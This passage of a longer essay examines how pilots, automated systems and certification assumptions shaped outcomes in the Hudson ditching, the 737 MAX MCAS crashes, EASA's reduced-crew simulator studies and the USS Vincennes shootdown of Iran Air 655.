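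Scoring the captain's decision against the best simulator result penalizes him for lacking information that nobody in the cockpit had. It also ignores the consequences of a failed attempt. Seven of the fifteen simulated attempts failed even with advance warning and an immediate turn, and a real aircraft that fell short of LaGuardia could have come down in one of the most crowded places in the country. His decision should be judged by which option looked best given what he could have known after half a minute. The Board concluded that ditching "provided the highest probability that the accident would be survivable."

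A good outcome can also make a decision look better than it was, so the survival of everyone on Flight 1549, five of them with serious injuries, does not prove that the captain chose well. The water was at 41°F. Passengers on the wings were soon standing in it, some up to their waists, and the first ferry arrived within about four minutes only because ferries were working that stretch of the river. The Board thought that some people would probably have drowned otherwise. The captain's decision would have been just as good in that case. The aircraft also happened to carry rafts meant for long flights over water, though this route did not require them, and about 64 people used them. Rosenkrans (2010), in *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)*, notes that the Board agreed with the public's sense that luck had helped.

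A computer might not need 35 seconds, because it could calculate the gliding range continuously, as Auto GCAS calculates its recovery path, and start the turn at once. The simulator runs suggest that this would sometimes have been enough to reach LaGuardia. But the engines' electronic controls could not show the crew that the damage was beyond repair, so a computer relying on the same data might not have detected this either. The direct route back also crossed Manhattan, so the program's designers would have had to decide in advance how much risk to people on the ground to accept for a better chance of saving the passengers.

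### What the Airbus protections did

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep for them to produce enough lift. On an A320, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces. In their normal mode, these computers keep the angle of attack from exceeding a safe maximum. The captain could therefore pull the stick all the way back just above the river, to raise the nose and soften the landing, without any risk of stalling.

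The captain did not know that the protection could weaken his nose-up commands, and Airbus's training did not mention this feature. The aircraft was slow enough to be in its protected mode from 150 feet down. In the last 50 feet, the computers weakened his commands, although about 3.5 degrees remained before the maximum angle. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. The NTSB found that the aircraft had behaved as designed and given the best performance available at that weight and configuration. It attributed the hard landing partly to low speed. The captain believed that he had stayed safely above the minimum recommended speed, but flight data showed that he was 15 to 19 knots below it in the last 200 feet.

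The A320 has a spoken warning for low speed, but the designers gave ground-proximity warnings priority over it. The ground-proximity system produced a stream of warnings as the aircraft approached the river, so the crew probably never got the low-speed warning they needed.

To certify the A320 for landing on water, Airbus had assumed that it would touch down on a path about half a degree below horizontal and that the fuselage would stay mostly intact. The assumption about the fuselage was sound for that path, but nobody had checked whether pilots could fly such an approach without engines. When investigators tested this in a simulator, the path was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees in 11 of 12 usable runs. The only pilot to fly a shallower path was an Airbus test pilot, who used a technique of levelling off just above the water at high speed. The real landing was at 3.4 degrees. Water came in at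 the back and made the rear rafts unusable.

### How MCAS worked

An assumption of this kind contributed to 346 deaths on the 737 MAX, a version of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, first certified in 1967. Boeing found that the MAX's new, larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Among other changes, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose back down.

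MCAS did this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots also move the stabiliser, using switches on the control wheel, to "trim" the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for slow flight) were fully retracted, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with speed.

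The 737 MAX has two sensors for the angle of attack, one on each side, and a high reading from either was enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser. MCAS stopped if the pilot used the trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, it moved the stabiliser again. This made sense when the reading was correct, but when a broken sensor was stuck on a high value, MCAS would move the stabiliser again each time the pilot undid the movement.

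Auto GCAS does not act when a component it relies on has failed, but Boeing gave MCAS no similar safeguard for when its sensor and the aircraft's matching second sensor gave different readings. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser as separate safety issues.

Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but during development, in 2016, it decided to revise the system to improve handling near the stall at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes this as turning a fairly benign system into a much more aggressive one. It also raises the question of whether poor communication kept people from seeing the consequences.

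### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Before an airliner is approved, its manufacturer rates how bad each possible failure would be, from "minor" through "major" and "hazardous" to "catastrophic". Worse ratings bring stricter design requirements. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It expected such a failure to be rare and thought it might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload.

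Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and immediately trim away the extra force. If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. According to CBS News, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB found them consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

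Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and feel the nose drop and the column grow heavy, but Boeing did not simulate a fault that would cause this. In flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and brings up messages that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing's pilots faced one clear problem and did not have to do most of the work of finding out what was wrong, as was also true of the pilots in the Toulouse simulations who turned straight for LaGuardia.

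Internal Boeing data from 2012 should have raised doubts. According to CBS News, which drew on a congressional report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded this over several years, but Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers. Business Jet Traveler quotes the congressional investigators as acknowledging that no rule required it to.

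In both accidents the first automatic movement of the stabiliser lasted nine or ten seconds. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate, a pilot who reacts in four seconds stops it before it is halfway, while one who takes ten seconds lets it finish. The 2012 test came before the low-speed revision, so it can't show exactly how a pilot would have coped with the final version, but it did measure the reaction time that the rating assumed.

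### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and his display showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's. The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude and then its speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, during which MCAS could not act, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

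A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several automatic movements, the captain used the cutout switches. When he turned the electric trim back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the trim off again. The crew continued to their destination, trimming by hand.

That flight is the best evidence that pilots could handle the failure, but its crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. They worked out the problem only after several activations. The NTSB found that on all three flights with the fault, including the later one in Ethiopia, the pilots' responses differed from those assumed in the hazard rating.

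After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading, telling pilots to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 appear to have tried to do this. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, their left sensor read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one. The captain only partly countered the first nose-down movement. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the flight data suggest that the crew then set the switches to cutout. They now had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

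About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim seems to have been on again, perhaps because the crew wanted its help to raise the nose. They made two brief nose-up corrections. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had known and used the right procedure, but it was not enough because the stabiliser was already badly out of position.

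### The person inside the safety figure

The chance of a crash from a failure like this is roughly

*P* = *f* × *q*

where *f* is how often the failure occurs per flight and *q* is the share of crews who do not recover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sensor fails in this way once in a million flights. If every crew recovers, *q* is zero and so is the risk. If one crew in three does not, there is a crash every three million flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the worldwide average, for fatal airliner crashes of every kind, as one in 2.5 to 3 million flights, so this one fault would about double the danger of flying. Two of the three crews who actually met the fault were lost. Three flights are far too few to estimate *q*, but they are enough to rule out treating it as negligible.

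An optimistic value of *q* also raises the *f* that designers will accept. If they expect crews to recover from a failure, they give it a milder rating, which allows it to happen more often. Engineers can test a sensor thousands of times to find *f*, but nobody had tested *q* with all the alarms that a real sensor failure would set off. The rating still looked like a property of the machine. So did the A320's ditching certificate, which depended on an unstated quantity, how often a pilot could achieve a half-degree approach.

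The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry, which had already found no satisfactory way to assess human error in a given design. In 2019 the Board asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to make Boeing consider every alarm that could accompany a failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further. It called the guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times out of date, and wanted designers to remove hazards where they can and rely on pilots less. This does not have to mean more automation, since a version of MCAS that shut itself off when the sensors disagreed would have done less and been safer.

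Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, spoke of a "gap" between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed and what the crews experienced, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames both Boeing's design and the FAA's oversight. The international team found that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to judge Boeing's proposal for certifying it, as AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested the certification complied with the rules. That may well be true, and the House staff treat it as the most damning point, since an aircraft that met the rules crashed twice in five months.

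The Hudson captain could explain his choice afterwards because he had understood his situation well enough to make one. The MAX captains had the same legal authority and responsibility for their flights, but the House report describes pilots as uninformed about MCAS. According to Business Jet Traveler, an alert meant to tell them that the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. In its safety case, Boeing relied on the crews to correct a system that it had not properly explained to them.

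## Can one pilot and an autopilot replace two pilots?

During the cruise on a long flight, the autopilot does nearly all the flying, and the pilots may have little to do for hours. Some manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot monitors the aircraft during this time while the other sleeps. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would leave one pilot alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

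In June 2025, researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that they could not show extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) to be as safe as flying with two pilots. Airlines do not yet fly this way, so there was no accident record to study. The researchers relied on interviews, a survey of pilots, earlier research and two small simulator experiments.

### The proposal and the test it had to pass

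European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. Very long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would reduce the number of pilots an airline needs. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether airliners could fly with one pilot at the controls. Airbus expected the technology to be ready in some of its aircraft by 2025.

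Pilots already nap in the cockpit under European guidance. One may sleep for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would be alone for two to two and a half hours while the other slept, with the autopilot on throughout. If something went wrong, the lone pilot would press a button to call the other back.

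The proposal had to be as safe as flying with two pilots. This test is relative, so a pass would not mean that eMCO was perfectly safe, nor a failure that it was especially dangerous. The test also puts the burden of proof on those who want the change.

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) applied the test to about two dozen situations that can arise in cruise, from a routine radio call to an engine fire. For each one, they asked what would do the second pilot's job.

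### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiment most directly relevant to command. In September 2024, nine two-person crews, one per test day, flew two emergencies in a full-motion Airbus A350 simulator at a training centre in Munich.

The captain always rested while the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew. The researchers fixed the roles this way because a captain flying alone might have decided everything without the first officer. Instead of sleeping, the captains waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar until the first officer called, and a researcher brought them back two or three minutes later.

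People think poorly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. For 15 minutes after the call, the procedure therefore allowed the captain only to watch, read the displays and listen to a briefing, not to act or help make decisions.

In the first scenario, a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires was passing Portugal when the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. Ten minutes later he was unconscious, and after another ten he was awake and stable, with a doctor beside him. About five minutes after that, the doctor asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, got worse until the airport closed. The researchers gave that news only to the pilot flying.

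In the second scenario, a flight from Munich to San Francisco had just begun crossing the North Atlantic when one of its two hydraulic systems overheated. The pilots' checklist listed this kind of alarm as a reason to end the solo segment. As the captain sat down again, the other hydraulic system began to fail. The aircraft depended on electrical backup and needed a much longer runway, and the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

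### What the rating scales measured

After each scenario, the pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which asks about six things, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 10 for each. For awareness of the situation, they used ten more ratings, also from 0 to 10. Three of these cover how demanding the situation was (*D*), four how much attention the pilot could supply (*S*), and three how well the pilot understood it (*U*). The score is

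*SA* = *U* − (*D* − *S*)

A pilot whose ratings add up to 20 for understanding, 15 for demand and 28 for attention would score 20 − (15 − 28) = 33, out of a possible 70.

| Typical rating | Sick passenger | Hydraulic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying: mental demand before the captain resumed duty | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Pilot flying: mental demand afterwards | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Pilot flying: awareness before the captain resumed duty | 39.0 | 32.8 |
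| Pilot flying: awareness afterwards | 44.7 | 37.4 |
| Captain: awareness before resuming duty | 49.6 | 46.9 |
| Captain: awareness afterwards | 48.3 | 38.6 |

Most of the pilots found the hydraulic failure hard work, though their ratings of mental demand ranged from 0 (two pilots) to the maximum of 10 (another two). All of them switched off the correct pumps. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, which he blamed on his workload, and he noticed only because it set off another alarm.

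Captains who had missed the start of the emergency rated themselves as more aware than the first officers who had been there all along. Several pilots said the A350's displays made it easy to catch up, which may be part of the explanation. But the formula for the awareness score also subtracts demand, so a captain who is only watching scores higher than a first officer who is doing all the work.

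A rating of this kind also cannot show that a pilot has missed something. One first officer chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. He gave the lowest awareness score of any pilot flying in that scenario, but he probably filled in the form after discovering his mistake.

### When to call the captain

In the hydraulic failure, all nine first officers called the captain within a few minutes of the first alarm, following the checklist. With the sick passenger, they had to decide for themselves when to call. Four called after the first or second message from the cabin, because they expected to get busier and wanted the captain to follow events. The other five waited until the doctor asked to land. Under the 15-minute rule, their captains could not take part in decisions until about a quarter of an hour after that request.

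Calling early is not always better. The passenger recovered for a while, and an early call would have interrupted the captain's rest. Some of the more experienced pilots said their priority was to reach the destination, not to end the solo segment at the first sign of a medical problem. Crews thought first officers would generally call earliest and captains latest, though nine crews are too few to test this.

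The simulator could not reproduce the pressure not to wake the captain. First officers said they would worry about doing so for nothing. Airlines could add to this pressure if regulators let them schedule longer working hours because pilots can sleep during the flight. A flight planned that way might not be able to reach its destination legally if that sleep were interrupted. But Rutten and colleagues do not expect eMCO to bring economic benefits without longer working hours.

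### Who is in command while the captain wakes up?

The captain remains responsible for the flight while asleep. This is already true on long flights, when captains leave the cockpit to rest, and some captains in the experiment said that senior first officers occasionally divert without waking them. But on those flights two other pilots are at the controls and can check each other. Under the eMCO procedure, a captain could be sitting in the cockpit, fully responsible, and still not be allowed to take part in the decision.

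In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer began a diversion before the captain had returned and the 15 minutes had passed, and in four of those eight the crew later changed the airport. Other first officers waited. One kept flying towards Iceland with both hydraulic systems failing so that the captain could join the decision, taking the aircraft further from the airports in Britain. A first officer told the researchers that a diversion "is not a SFO decision" (SFO means senior first officer) and that 15 minutes was a long time to wait.

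Not all four changes can be counted as mistakes that a second pilot corrected. The Lisbon diversion was clearly a mistake, but two of the other changes sent the aircraft to London, which had longer runways and was about an hour further away. Three crews had left the working thrust reversers out of their landing distance calculations, which ruled out the nearer airports. The researchers could not tell whether the crews had done this on purpose, or whether a longer runway was worth an extra hour in a damaged aircraft. Having two pilots gave the crew a chance to reconsider but didn't guarantee a better decision.

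Captains broke the 15-minute rule in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic ones by calculating landing distances, entering data in the flight computer and joining in the decisions. The workload ratings therefore understate what a first officer would face if the captain obeyed the rule. The captains had not been asleep, so they had less reason to hold back than a pilot who had just woken up. But several thought that adrenaline would wake them faster than the rule assumed, and that pilots should judge for themselves when to resume. Rutten and colleagues warn in their risk assessment that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and that it can last up to 35 minutes.

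One remedy is for the captain to delegate more clearly before leaving. If the two pilots have agreed on diversion airports and on what should trigger a diversion, the first officer can act at once within limits the captain has set. This is close to Filler's argument about commanders who set the bounds of an automated weapon in advance. Such delegation works less well when circumstances change, as they did when Lisbon closed.

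### A test with real sleep

In a separate experiment, pilots did sleep. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) put five crews in an A320 simulator early in the morning, after the pilots had slept about three and a half hours on average. This time the captain flew while the first officer slept. For three crews, the researchers cut the first officer's rest short with news that the destination had closed, then started an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews faced the same fire about an hour after the first officer had woken.

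The crews with newly woken first officers pushed the engine's fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, and the other crews after 0.9. Sleep inertia made no visible difference to speed. However, one of the three woken first officers did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. An average of reaction times would not show that this crew had lost its cross-check.

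Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone. The experiment probably exaggerated their fatigue, because they could not have the coffee or food that pilots normally use to stay awake.

### What the study concluded

EASA says that, judged against current cockpits and "within the limits of the research", an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for eMCO. The study did not find that eMCO is dangerous, and it did not test the new cockpits that manufacturers say they would build for it.

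Rutten and colleagues identify several jobs of the second pilot that nothing else can yet do. The most basic is noticing that the other pilot is ill. In an earlier simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No single instrument can detect every kind of incapacitation, and a flight attendant looking in every 15 minutes would often take much longer to notice. A second pilot also catches the other's slips, which a pilot checking their own work may repeat.

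Another gap is toilet breaks, since healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them and a solo segment might last two and a half. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask in that time.

### Why rare failures are so hard to rule out

More simulator sessions would help, but no realistic number could settle the question directly. Suppose that something fails with probability *p* in each hour, independently of other hours. The chance of getting through *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. The largest *p* that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

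*e*⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so *p* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

The same rule works for flights or simulator runs in place of hours. The Munich researchers stopped each run once the crew had chosen where to land. Even if all nine crews had gone on to land safely with failed hydraulics, a true failure rate of more than one in four would still have been plausible. (For so few trials, the exact formula gives 28 percent and the shortcut 33.)

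For large airliners, engineers aim to keep each catastrophic kind of system failure to about one per billion flight hours. Showing this from flight records alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 solo hours a year, that would take 1,000 years, and a single catastrophe would increase the hours needed. Airlines could not start collecting these hours until a regulator had approved eMCO.

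Engineers therefore split the risk into two parts, as with MCAS. Here *f* is how often a pilot becomes incapacitated, and *q* is how often the backup then fails. The project's reports differ on *f*. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, give 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours, or 45 per billion. The eMCO report puts sudden, complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is also a rate per hour, it equals 1,000 per billion.

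To stay within one crash per billion hours, the backup could fail in at most one in 45 incapacitations at the lower rate, or one in 1,000 at the higher. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take about 135 or 3,000 staged incapacitations without a failure, which is possible but would need a lot of simulator time.

The parts may not be independent, though, because the fatigue that makes one pilot fall asleep at the controls at four in the morning also makes the other harder to wake. Subtle incapacitation is also far more common than sudden collapse. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, thousands of times the rate of sudden collapse. Most of these cases were probably harmless, and the survey seems to have counted ordinary tiredness, but nobody knows how many would have become dangerous without a colleague there to notice.

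The two-pilot crew has not passed such a test either. American data cited by Rutten and colleagues show 51 pilot incapacitations on scheduled airlines in the 1980s, and the other pilot landed safely every time. By the same rule, 51 successes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent. The best argument for two pilots is their long record in real service, which eMCO lacks. In charter and other on-demand flights over the same period, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Those flights had no second pilot to wake, so they are more relevant to SiPO than to eMCO.

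### Manufacturers, unions and regulators in late 2026

Airbus's aims for an eMCO cockpit, set out in a 2022 presentation, included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, helping the pilot with system failures and making a safe toilet break possible, while preserving the pilot's role and responsibilities. The study judged eMCO in cockpits not designed for it. Manufacturers could fairly object to this, but they did not give the researchers the details needed to assess the new systems. Boeing has publicly taken a different position from Airbus. In Air Line Pilot Podcast's *Inside Boeing’s Safety Culture with Don Ruhmann*, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer explains why the company is focused on two pilots.

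Pilots' unions oppose the idea. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit, in Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, rejects a cockpit crew of one in any phase of flight and says that supporters have not proved their claims about fatigue. The EASA study supports the union on that point, because it could not determine whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested. AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In* reports that Jason Ambrosi, re-elected president of ALPA, an American and Canadian union representing more than 80,000 pilots, will continue the union's opposition to single-pilot airline flying.

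In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, "Safety Starts with 2". In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Ambrosi calls leaving one pilot alone at the controls "a dangerous idea", and the flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson says that "one pilot means no backup". Both claims go further than the evidence, because under eMCO a backup pilot is on board, though asleep, and the study did not settle how much that matters. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but the researchers also found no substitute for the cross-checking that Ambrosi defends.

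In September 2026 the FAA said it would stop issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two (National Law Review, *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*, 2026). The FAA found that these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of a group of other Citations. Both groups were flying with one pilot, so the comparison does not show what a second pilot adds and is not evidence against eMCO. The agency also found poor training and falsified records among those using the exemptions.

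EASA has not ruled out single-pilot flights, but it wants more research and new technology before it goes further, according to Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. It plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and lighten their workload, and to try it first with two pilots. It is also writing rules for AI in aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a decision aid that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty, much like the diversion adviser that pilots in the Munich experiment asked for. The aid's maker says that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

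Trying the technology with two pilots first is sensible. Airlines could learn how often an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot or raises a false alarm, with a second pilot there to catch its mistakes. But these trials would not show how a pilot uses the decision aid after two hours alone, or whether a first officer would wake the captain in time.

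## Air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

An air-defence crew has to decide whether something on a radar screen is an enemy, usually within minutes and without seeing it. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after their computers had shown enemy missiles that were not there.

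The Vincennes only partly supports trusting the machine, because one of the sailors' mistakes began with an awkward piece of equipment. The Patriot crews did what the Army had trained them to do, so the losses in 2003 are not a clear case for trusting people either.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. It had followed them into Iranian territorial waters, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014). The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft at once and direct missiles at them.

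During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and fighters. It flew for seven minutes. The official U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes in its *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

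The ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away as it left the runway. American ships had standing guidance to treat every flight from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". About three minutes later a sailor announced it was an F-14 fighter. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the crew told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, W. C. Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

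Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected none of the radar signals an attacking fighter might send out. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away. Two missiles hit it 38 seconds later, killing all 290 people on board.

Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds between Rogers first hearing of a possible threat and his decision to fire. In those minutes one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship heeled over in a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to aim the other gun at the boats. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

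### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, past 12,000 feet when the captain fired | Descending, to 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification code | 6760, in the mode that airliners use | Also 1100, in a military mode that Iranian F-14s used |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

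The F-14 report came from a sailor who was reading identification codes. Aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The sailor selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but his code reader did not follow a selected aircraft automatically, and he left it set to the distance of the runway for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so he may well have picked up the code of a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas.

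Another sailor then labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens that Rogers was watching. Those screens could show labels the crew had typed but not an aircraft's current altitude, which an officer had to read from a small readout on a console.

A petty officer responsible for relaying aircraft information called out, with growing urgency, that the airliner was descending. His own readout would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure the aircraft was an F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out only the distance, which was shrinking, and others mistook the numbers for altitudes. One supervisor's account gave an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell.

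The airliner's track number may have caused further confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had given it. A British ship's data link soon assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one of the Vincennes's operators called up that track for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the crew's report. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of numbers on the data link, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

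Rogers relied on one trusted officer for the air picture while he fought the boats. That officer could have checked the aircraft's height on the console in front of him but did not. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. Moving him to the captain's side had also left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. In the last minute or so, the inexperienced officer pressed the wrong button five times while the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

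The Sides tracked the same airliner from about 18 miles to the east. Its captain noted a height of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The crew of the Sides had an easier task than the crew of the Vincennes, because the airliner was not heading for their ship and they were not fighting the gunboats, but they showed that it was possible to read the radar correctly that morning.

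### Would correct data have saved the airliner?

Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the ship's data had been his only source. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the crew's errors were critical. He argued that even without the F-14 report, the ship would have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield, which was closing on it during a battle and ignoring its warnings. He added that even at 13,000 feet the aircraft was low enough to attack within the next nine miles. Crist thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

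Crowe was probably right about the label, but his argument about the altitude is less convincing. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and Rogers had already held his fire once when the evidence was mixed. A correct report of a steady climb might have led him to wait again, though not for long, because the ship's defensive missiles became less effective inside ten miles.

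He could infer little from the airliner's silence, because a hostile pilot would not have answered and the airliner's pilots were unlikely to answer either. The Vincennes sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and the inquiry found the standard wording ambiguous because pilots could not tell which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's pilots were busy climbing and talking to controllers, and were probably not listening on the civil distress frequency.

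Aegis measured the aircraft's position and movement, but as Crowe pointed out, its makers had never advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. A fully automatic ship would therefore have needed a rule for an unidentified aircraft that approaches from an enemy airfield and ignores warnings. If the rule had been to fire, the ship would have killed the same 290 people even with perfect data.

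### Who answered for Flight 655

Crowe's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes, describing an aircraft outside its normal corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty then found the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor.

Crowe and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, attributed the errors to the stress of combat, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that no officer or sailor would be disciplined. The Pentagon told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a second release of the inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Crowe held Iran principally responsible because it had let an airliner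 fly into a gunfight. In a 1996 settlement, the United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, according to The Black Vault, a site that collects declassified documents.

Filler separates four senses of "responsible". The Navy gave an explanation, and nobody disputed that the captain had the duty, but the Navy blamed none of its own people. The practical remedies concerned the equipment and the operators. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to show height on the large screens and to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft, and Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators.

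*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents, and it uses the Vincennes and the Patriot losses as cases. The Vincennes's code reader and missing height display support that argument, but neither explains why an officer ignored a correct number in front of him.

### How a Patriot battery chooses its targets

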